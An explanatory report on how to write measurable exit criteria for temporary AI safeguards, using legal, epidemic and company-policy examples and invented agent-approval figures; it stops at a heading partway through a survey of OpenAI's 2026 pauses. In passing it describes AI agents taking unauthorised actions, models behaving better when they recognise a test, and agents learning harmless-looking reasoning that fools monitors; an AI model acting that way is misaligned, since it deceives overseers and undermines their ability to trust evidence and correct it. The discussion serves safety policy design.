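# Setting measurable exit criteria for temporary AI safeguards

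## What an exit criterion is and what it must specify

A temporary safeguard is a safety measure that a company or government adopts and says it intends to lift or relax later. In AI, examples include a pause in training, a ban on internet access, a block on a model's release, and a rule that a human must approve each action a system takes. The exit criterion is the condition that must hold before the safeguard ends. Whoever writes it must state what result would justify ending the safeguard, and usually must estimate when that will happen, since other people plan around the date. The U.S. Endangered Species Act, in the provision at issue in *Save the Bull Trout v. Skipwith* (D. Mont. 2021), similarly requires the government to write recovery plans with "objective, measurable criteria" for taking a species off the protected list and estimates of the time required.

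A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, for instance by running code or sending messages, rather than only answering as a chatbot would. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it for the outcomes of its actions. Red-teaming is testing a system or safeguard by deliberately attacking it.

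### Starting a safeguard and ending it

Writers on AI policy have paid most attention to the condition that starts a safeguard. Karnofsky (2024), in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place and must delay release or further development until it does. His example is a model that could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. That ability is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become required. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The conditions described there for halting deployment and for halting development both apply when a dangerous capability emerges before the protections against it are ready.

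Such policies leave readers to infer when a safeguard ends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on, among other things, whether they would put development on hold "until sufficient controls are implemented". When the hold ends therefore depends on what counts as sufficient. The paper gave Meta 50% on this point, crediting a clear commitment to stop but asking for more detail on how development stops. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave the experts it polled a definition of a threshold that also leaves out when protections can be removed. It defined a threshold as a predefined point above which additional protections are deemed necessary.

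A policy-maker cannot write an exit criterion by simply reversing the entry condition. A model that can advise someone building a weapon will still be able to do so months later, so a safeguard introduced because of that capability needs a different condition for ending, usually better protection. The same applies to a safeguard introduced after an accident, because the accident cannot be undone.

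Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses how a safeguard ends most directly. Finke considers a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and a condition for ending the treaty a "termination condition". Raising the cap far enough has the same effect as ending the treaty, so an exit can happen in steps. Finke also reviewed eight existing regimes, including the START nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave.

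### A date, a measurement or a judgement

A sunset date is a calendar date on which a measure ends, regardless of any measurement. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, so Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability, and also on precedent. Finke rates it low on accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks the actual risk. The safeguard expires with the problem unsolved if safety work goes more slowly than hoped, and stays in place for months without doing anything useful if the work goes faster. Developers who feel sure the measure will expire can also spend the remaining time preparing to scale up the day after.

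An exit tied to a measured condition comes sooner if the work goes quickly and later if it goes slowly. In March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) compared social distancing triggered by hospital cases with social distancing of fixed length, and concluded that the triggers were more robust to uncertainty. If progress is slow, the danger is that a temporary measure becomes permanent without anybody having decided that it should. If progress is fast, the danger is that people manipulate the measurement. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying the condition whatever its intent, and allows that someone who wants the limits to stay might work just as hard to keep it from being met.

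A named body can use its judgement to weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, and this approach works whether progress is fast or slow, provided the body is competent and free of pressure, which are demanding conditions. The 166 experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (a mean of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2). They rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). Finke adds that, under a treaty, states may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the expert council they appoint, and may refuse to join if the council's decisions are final.

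An exit criterion can specify a measurement without settling who makes the final decision. In *Friends of Blackwater v. Salazar* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the end of protection for the West Virginia northern flying squirrel. The Fish and Wildlife Service's 1990 recovery plan had set four criteria for ending protection, including stable or growing populations in at least 80% of designated areas. The agency ended protection in 2008 with several criteria unmet. It had no population figures and relied on "persistence", meaning continued captures at known sites. By 2006 scientists had caught 1,063 squirrels at 107 sites, compared with ten known animals in 1985. Critics replied that squirrels can persist at a site while their numbers fall. A lower court agreed with the critics, but the appeals court reversed that decision over one judge's dissent, calling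 a recovery plan "a statement of intention, not a contract". The agency may well have been right about the squirrel, but readers could not have predicted its decision from the 1990 plan, and making such decisions predictable is much of the purpose of publishing a criterion.

Governments can combine all three. According to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021), Germany's federal "emergency brake" of spring 2021 applied only once parliament had found an epidemic of national scope. Restrictions then began in a district when new infections over seven days exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days, and ended there when the figure stayed below 100 on five consecutive working days. The provisions were also set to expire on 30 June 2021, according to the federal constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), so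 a district still above 100 on 1 July would have lost its restrictions anyway. Finke's recommendation for an AI treaty combines the elements differently. Limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they would then have to choose between two more years and termination.

### The parts of a complete criterion

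Vague criteria have identifiable gaps. One way for AI self-improvement to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is for AI to produce a "generational" model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody has defined a generational improvement, a way to compare releases, or the length of "several months". It proposes halting instead when METR's 50% time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time) passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. This specifies a metric, a value and an evaluator, but not how certain the measurement must be or what would end the halt. Somebody would also have to build test tasks that take skilled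 people two months.

In an invented example, a company requires a human to approve every action its agents take. It has announced that it will drop the rule once the agents take an unauthorised action in at most 0.1% of tasks. The right-hand column below gives a full specification of this criterion, and everything in it is also invented.

| Part | What it fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The quantity and its unit | Share of tasks in which the agent takes at least one action outside its written permissions |
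| Threshold | The value at which the decision changes | At most 0.1% of tasks, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Required confidence | How sure the evaluator must be | 95% confidence that the true rate, and not only the observed one, is at or below 0.1% |
| Test conditions | What the evaluator tests, and in what setting | A random sample of the company's real tasks, run in an isolated copy of its systems with the approval step switched off; same model, tools and harness (the software around the model) as in live use |
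| Who measures | The source of the number | An outside evaluator with full access to the logs, after a red team has tried to slip unauthorised actions past the logging |
| Who decides | The body that lifts the safeguard, and its discretion | The company's safety committee, which may not lift the rule while the criterion is unmet, and must give written reasons if it keeps the rule afterwards |
| Hold time | How long the result must last | Three monthly tests in a row; a new model restarts the count |
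| Reimposition trigger | The condition, set in advance, that brings the safeguard back | A rate above 0.2% in any month of live use, or one unauthorised action that causes serious damage |

An exit criterion should specify whether breaches are counted per action or per task, because the choice can affect whether a change in risk is detected. Suppose an agent commits one breach in every 50,000 actions. If its tasks take 50 actions each, about 0.1% of tasks contain a breach, and the company may lift the rule. If the same agent moves on to tasks of 200 actions, the share rises to about 0.4%, but a per-action criterion would miss the increase because the rate per action has not changed.

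Test conditions are a subtler problem, because the safeguard itself can produce the good result. If a human approves each action, an agent's record in live use will look clean, but that record is not evidence of how it would behave without the human. Hospital cases under lockdown have the same defect, because infections in the Imperial team's simulations rose again once the measures were relaxed. Finke similarly doubts that a period with few or no AI incidents under restrictions is sufficient evidence that unrestricted development would be safe. The invented company therefore tests its agent with the approval step turned off, in an environment where a breach does no harm.

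When the test is an attack, the criterion must also specify how much effort the attackers make. Finke describes a red-teaming exercise by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and none drew harmful output from the system on all ten test cases. In an open challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A result of "no successful attack" therefore means little without the number of attackers, their time and their incentives.

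Experts in the survey agreed most strongly with the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which had the highest mean (1.56) of the 98 statements. They were far less settled on whether thresholds should be numerical. About 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. A body that prefers argument to a single number can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The body would still need to specify most of the items in the table.

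### Why lifting takes a stricter number than reimposing

Measured rates vary from sample to sample. If the agents' true rate were 0.1% and the company used 0.1% both to lift the approval rule and to reimpose it, the rule would go on and off by chance from month to month. Switching is disruptive because staff have to return to reviewing, customers have to change their workflows, and people stop taking the rule seriously. If the company instead lifts the rule at 0.1% and reimposes it at 0.2%, it keeps whatever arrangement it has while the rate is between the two. This is inconsistent, since at 0.15% the company would require approval if it had not yet lifted the rule but not if it had. The company should therefore choose the reimposition trigger first, at a rate it could tolerate for as long as detection and response take, and then set the lifting threshold below it.

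The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team simulated such a gap for Great Britain, with distancing starting above 100 intensive-care cases a week and ending below 50. With all four of its measures in use, a reproduction number of 2.4 and a starting trigger of 400 cases, the team predicted 39,000 deaths over two years if distancing ended at a quarter of the trigger and 51,000 if it ended at three quarters. The lower exit threshold made each spell of distancing longer but hardly changed the total share of time under distancing. These are model outputs, and AI agents are not an epidemic, but a stricter exit criterion for an AI safeguard involves the same tradeoff between less harm and longer spells of restriction. The team also warned that hospital figures lag new measures by two to three weeks, and a trigger on a lagging metric has to be lower to allow for the delay.

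Germany used the same threshold, 100, for starting and stopping, but required three days to start and five working days to stop. The invented criterion has both kinds of asymmetry, since one bad month brings the rule back and removing it takes three good ones. Karnofsky recommends a comparable margin at entry, saying protections should start when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present.

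### Protections, behaviour and the outside world

A criterion can measure the protections a developer has installed, the model's behaviour, or the state of the world around it. Installed protections are the easiest to check, because an auditor can confirm that access controls exist and that a monitor is running. A hold "until sufficient controls are implemented" uses this kind of criterion, which doesn't show how well the protections work. Behaviour, such as the rate of unauthorised actions, is more closely related to the harm, but measuring it depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

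Exit criteria can also cover conditions outside the model, since risk depends on those too. Karnofsky notes that tight control over DNA synthesis and other key materials might make some weapons infeasible to build even with expert advice. A safeguard against such advice could then become unnecessary even if the model stayed the same. Incident counts are another external measure. Finke cites a tally of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, but regards a fall in such numbers as weak evidence for relaxing limits, partly because someone who wanted the limits to stay could stage incidents.

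All of these measurements can go out of date, because capability usually rises while a safeguard is in force. Finke points out that even a cap on training compute would not stop this rise, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. More capable agents take on longer tasks and find more ways round an obstacle, which delays the exit unless protection improves faster.

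The arithmetic is simple. Let *c* be the share of tasks in which the agent would take an unauthorised action if nothing stopped it, and *s* the share of those tasks in which automatic monitors and permission limits prevent every such action. The rate that the criterion measures is

*r* = *c* × (1 − *s*).

With invented values of *c* = 2% and *s* = 95%, *r* is 0.1%, exactly at the threshold. If the next model has *c* = 4%, *r* doubles to 0.2% with the same monitors, and *s* must rise to 97.5% to bring it back to 0.1%. The developer gets closer to meeting the exit criterion only if the share that slips through shrinks by a larger factor than *c* grows. Training the agent to keep to its permissions also helps, by lowering *c*.

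The kind of safeguard affects how hard this is. During a pause in training, the developer's own newest model doesn't change, so any improvement in protection counts towards the exit. Requiring human approval of actions doesn't slow the next model, and under the invented criterion each new model also resets the count of good months to zero.

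## Written proposals and company policies for lifting safeguards

### Pauses that end on a condition

One detailed plan for pausing AI work and restarting it on evidence dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps for the companies that train frontier models:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop a biological weapon.
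2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer through further training, and adds controls such as limits on who can use it.
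5. The developers resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett leave most of the exit criterion unspecified. They call the danger threshold that starts the pause and the safety threshold that ends it "two sides of the same coin", though they suggest making the safety threshold stricter, so that a model may have to pass more demanding and more diverse tests than the ones it failed. They propose no value for either threshold. They write that someone would have to judge each case on technical, social and organisational grounds, and would probably need discretion to do so.

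Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a shared pause, which differ in who decides. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself under public pressure. In the others, the decision is made jointly by developers who have signed a contract, by an auditor they all share, or by a regulator. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of these to the voluntary version, partly because a developer that tests its own models can, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the models below the danger threshold. They also expect that, without an agreement, the other developers will want to restart before the one whose model failed. A criterion for ending a shared pause therefore has to specify whether each company may leave the pause based on its own test results.

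Repeating the failed test could show that further training had removed a dangerous ability or made the model refuse to use it. Lifting the safeguard also requires testing the new access controls, because the repeated test couldn't show that they keep the ability away from the wrong users.

Public campaigns for a pause have used much shorter end conditions. The open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Six months is easy to check, but "at least" makes it a minimum rather than an end date, and the letter included no measurement that would end the pause after that. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a pause to last until developers know how to build the most powerful systems safely and under democratic control. An observer could check part of the second condition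 by finding out whether a public body has the legal power to block a training run. Nobody can measure whether developers know how to build these systems safely until someone names the tests that would count.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Public support is the easiest of all these conditions to measure. A pollster would need a fixed question, a list of countries, a required share of support, and a period over which the share must hold, since a single accident could swing opinion.

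Surveys can measure scientific consensus too, though there is more room for dispute about whom to ask. Alaga and Schuett cite a poll of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. Agreement that high would count as consensus under most definitions, but with only 51 people, the result depends heavily on who was invited and who answered. Such a survey also measures experts' confidence in safety, which could be mistaken.

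### Limits that rise in steps

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques increases and human abilities grow. Each increase would need what Finke calls a relaxation condition.

OpenAI wants to define the limits mainly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words) that really came next, then

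perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity, the proposed metric, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because models split text into different tokens, which changes *n*. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. According to Diario TI, the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify it, and what would happen to a company that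 broke it.

A developer would use perplexity to decide when to stop. OpenAI's suggested criteria for going past the first threshold focus on monitorability, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability could be quantified fairly easily, for instance as the share of deliberately planted violations that a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. OpenAI expects that applying any such standards will still take some judgement.

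Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published a competing plan hours earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and to have the power to block their training or deployment. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Like a sunset date, the wait would end on schedule, so its value depends on whether the testers can use their power to block before then.

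### Why if-then commitments specify the entry better

Karnofsky's if-then commitments require protections once a model has a given capability. This trigger is easier to write than exit conditions because one demonstration can satisfy it, such as a tester getting the model to carry out a complete cyberattack. Ending the safeguard requires evidence that protections will hold against attackers who haven't tried yet, which no list of failed attacks can fully provide.

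The "then" half of an if-then commitment usually names protections without saying how well they must perform. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, used to contain such a commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, under which the company would temporarily pause training if its progress outstripped "our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The pause would therefore have ended once Anthropic complied with those procedures. An auditor could have checked compliance, but compliance would have made the model safe only if the procedures were good enough.

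The type of threshold also affects whether a model that crosses it can later fall back below it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the main companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, such as automating end-to-end attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the outcome, specifically whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model that crosses OpenAI's threshold will normally stay above it, but the same model could fall back below Google DeepMind's without changing if defenders repaired enough of the software it can attack.

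### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to turn outcome thresholds into numbers that outsiders can audit. For cyberattacks it works in five steps.

1. List the pathways by which people could do harm with the model, such as phishing by unskilled criminals or ransomware against small firms.
2. For each pathway *j*, estimate the number of attempts per year *N*, the probability *P* that an attempt succeeds, and the harm *h* from each success. Their product is the expected annual harm.
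3. Make the estimate once without AI and once with it, subtract, and add up the differences:

 Δ*H* = Σⱼ (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI − *N* × *P* × *h* without AI).

4. Multiply the result by an exposure factor *s* for the form of release. Public access through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, has a factor of 1. Restricted access has a lower one. A release of open weights, the files that let anybody run and modify the model, can have a factor above 1, because users can copy the model and strip out its safety features.
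5. Compare the total with a benchmark for unacceptable harm.

Small changes in ability can have large effects in step 2, because many attacks succeed only if every phase does. In a hypothetical attack with five phases, if each phase succeeds 60% of the time once the previous ones have, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If the success rate for each phase rises to 80%, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time.

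Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm, for a total of $200 million. With AI, they make 15,000 attempts and 4% succeed, for a total of $600 million. The model adds $400 million of expected harm if anyone can use it, or $40 million if vetting cuts exposure to a tenth.

Anterola and colleagues start their own calculation from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They model how much harm Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add, and compare the result with a $1 billion benchmark taken from California's frontier AI law, SB-53. Public access would far exceed the benchmark. A restricted release would stay below it only if effective exposure fell to about 1.5% of the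 level under public access, which implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. Use only inside the company comes much closer to the acceptable range. Whether access for vetted customers is acceptable depends on the assumptions.

These figures are illustrative, since the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors are the authors' own assumptions. The comparison also sets an annual total across all attacks against a legal trigger that applies to a single incident. The finding on public release has a wide margin for error, though. Added harm scales with the baseline, so even with a baseline of $100 billion a year, the added harm would be about $13 billion. The other assumptions would have to be very far off to bring it under $1 billion.

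The 1.5% figure is the most useful result for setting an exit criterion. A company that had blocked a model's release could open it to vetted customers once an auditor confirmed that exposure was below that level. Anterola and colleagues list the evidence such an audit would need, including how often identity checks approve the wrong customers, how often users evade monitoring, how well the model resists jailbreaks, and how secure its weights are. They treat the percentage as a target for audits and don't claim that any existing access scheme meets it.

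The method has gaps outside cyber risk. For biological weapons, the authors found the evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate. For AI that automates AI research, they propose replacing expected harm with a different measure. They would measure the rate of AI progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend.

They also leave the dollar figures out of their lowest trigger for stronger cyber safeguards. That trigger uses a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model meets the trigger if, with a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens, it completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model from before 2026 had completed it. The budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens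 improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Anterola and colleagues want the trigger to depend on a statistical lower bound, so that a single noisy result doesn't activate it. But the bound they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever at least one attempt succeeds, so one lucky success would still activate the trigger. This does little harm when starting a safeguard, because a false alarm only leads to some extra caution. The reverse rule, ending a safeguard after ten failed attempts, would be dangerous, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail all ten attempts in about 6% of tests.

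### Arguing the whole case

Some writers would replace the single number with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable, so a safety case still needs a threshold, though it may not be a number.

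In the invented company, a safety case for dropping human approval would begin with the claim that agents can act without it at acceptable risk. The measured rate of unauthorised actions would be evidence for one of several narrower claims needed to support this. Others would be that the test tasks resemble real work, that the agents don't behave better because they recognise a test, that the logs capture every breach, and that staff can undo the damage from the breaches that remain. A rate of 0.05% would not be enough if the logs were unreliable. A committee might accept a rate of 0.3% if every breach in the sample was trivial and reversible, although the company's written criterion would forbid accepting that rate.

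OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies this approach to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that making these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

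The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set specific "blocking thresholds", though the newspaper gives no figure for them. A blocking threshold stops a run from going ahead, so with a value and a method of measurement it would also define when the run may continue. It makes sense to limit evaluation awareness in this way, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test undermines the other evidence in the safety case. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines apply to RL training and not to deployment, so they wouldn't determine when a rule like the invented company's ends.

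People make the final decision under OpenAI's guidelines. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. With several vetoes, a run that should stay stopped would restart only if every reviewer wrongly approved it. However, the reviewers all work for the company and would feel the same commercial pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management.

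The same post calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations, but doubts that completing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of precautions can leave out a danger that nobody thought of, and completing every item doesn't show that the remaining risk is small. The post also asks OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This count is more relevant to an exit criterion for removing a safeguard, because it shows what the model would do if the safeguards failed.

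### What company policies say about relaxing safeguards

Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count of twelve published company policies, nine of which had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The conditions companies would accept for restarting are much less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave providers scores below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are prepared to accept. A company that hasn't defined its risk tolerance has no basis for setting an exit threshold.

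The law gives companies little reason to be more precise. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB-53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared across companies. A precise promise therefore carries a greater risk of penalty than a vague one.

**Anthropic.** Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, along with the condition for ending a pause, which was compliance with the company's own procedures. The new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, gives the reason that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the main change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one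 first. A competitor's release can thus relax the restriction even though Anthropic's own model has become no safer. The post adds that Karnofsky, whose primer had argued for if-then commitments, advocated the revision. He now regards the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake and favours aspirational goals.

Some of the goals are quite specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one from February 2026 on red-teaming the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would match or beat the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its protections. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding and promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. It declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

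This goal has a metric, a standard of comparison and a forecast date, which is more than most company pauses have had. Its wording doesn't commit Anthropic to lifting a safeguard when it meets the goal, but the same form would suit an exit criterion if it were tighter. Anthropic both built the method and judged the comparison, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether its findings passed the test of being "more substantial in aggregate". The bounties used for comparison ran from April to September, after Anthropic had set the goal, so nobody could have known in February exactly what standard the findings would have to meet.

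Anthropic is also working on a policy about the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, in its 19 October roadmap, the company says rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address how quickly development proceeds.

**OpenAI.** Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it is released. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, which could lead it to loosen or tighten them.

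The framework does have one explicit rule for relaxing its requirements. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it

- confirms rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly;
- assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
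- keeps its safeguards at a more protective level.

Outsiders could verify the public acknowledgement immediately and, with enough access to both companies, could compare their safeguards. The condition on overall risk is harder to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An expected-harm calculation could start from that definition, but somebody would have to decide how large an increase is "meaningful".

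Like Anthropic's clause, this one allows a company to relax its safeguards because of an event at another company. This can be reasonable, because if a dangerous system is already public, withholding a similar one may prevent little extra harm and give the market to the less careful developer. But if several companies have such a clause, one careless release allows a second company to relax its safeguards to just above the first's, and a third can then measure itself against both. Anterola and colleagues warn of the same pressure, which they describe as a race to the bottom, and propose a minimum that applies to everyone.

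OpenAI may yet replace the clause. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, it describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and again before public release. It also says that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), monitoring systems, and internet infrastructure security. The word "current" implies that the ban could end once these three things improve. Naming them is a useful start on an exit criterion, but readers can't tell from this how much improvement would be enough.

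### Numbers against judgement

Alaga and Schuett raise a well-known objection to numerical criteria, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The invented company could get its rate of unauthorised actions down to 0.1% without making its agents any safer. It could train them on tasks like those in the test, or fill the sample with easy ones. It could also widen the agents' written permissions, which would lower the rate immediately because actions that used to count as breaches would become authorised.

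Most of these tricks have a remedy. The company can fix the permissions and sampling method before testing starts, and let an outside evaluator choose the tasks. Using a more diverse set of tests, as Alaga and Schuett suggest for resuming after a pause, makes it harder to prepare for any one test. It is better to publish the threshold, so that outsiders can verify that the company met it, and keep the test tasks secret.

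These remedies target the company, but the model can distort the measure too. If training rewards an agent for reasoning that looks harmless, the agent may learn to reason that way while its actions stay the same. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then report an improvement that hasn't happened. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score it in training. More generally, companies should keep the evidence for lifting a safeguard separate from the signals they use in training.

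People who prefer numerical criteria object in turn that without them, those in charge can loosen or tighten the standard. In August 2026 OpenAI kept a large training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Under that wording, managers could call the evidence sufficient after a week of tests or still be asking for more after a year, depending on how hurried or nervous they are.

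Defenders of judgement can fairly reply that companies change written criteria too. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework while its models were reaching the thresholds in it. But changing a published commitment exposes a company to criticism that changing its mind does not. In the post on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, thezvi thanks the company for announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future trust harder. If the standard had been "more evidence of alignment", nobody could have made the same charge, because no one could have shown that the standard had changed.

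A better argument for judgement is that whoever sets the threshold can't foresee everything. A company might meet its threshold in the same week that researchers discover a new way of attacking its agents, and it would be foolish to lift the safeguard just because the threshold had been met. Anterola and colleagues allow for this, since their minimum triggers inform the decision about a release but don't settle it.

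The two positions are compatible if meeting the number is necessary for lifting the approval rule and judgement can only add further requirements, as in the invented criterion. This removes the discretion to lift the rule before the number is met, which is the discretion most likely to be abused under commercial pressure. The safety committee could still keep the rule indefinitely, so the company should also set a date by which the committee must publish either its decision to lift the rule or the specific evidence it is still waiting for.

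## How AI companies ended their pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its research several times in 2026 and restarted most of it within weeks. It published dated accounts before and after one of the restarts, so readers can compare the condition it named in advance with the reason it gave afterwards. The table covers the main pauses.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted | Reason it gave for restarting | What it still held back |
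|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet (July) | In stages | It had judged that the individual workload could resume safely | A significant number of workloads, as of 18 August |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | The largest planned RL run |
| The largest planned RL run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | Some smaller experimental runs |
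| Training and evaluation of its most capable models (20 September) | 1 October | Stronger containment after red-teaming | Live internet access during training |

### Restarting one workload at a time

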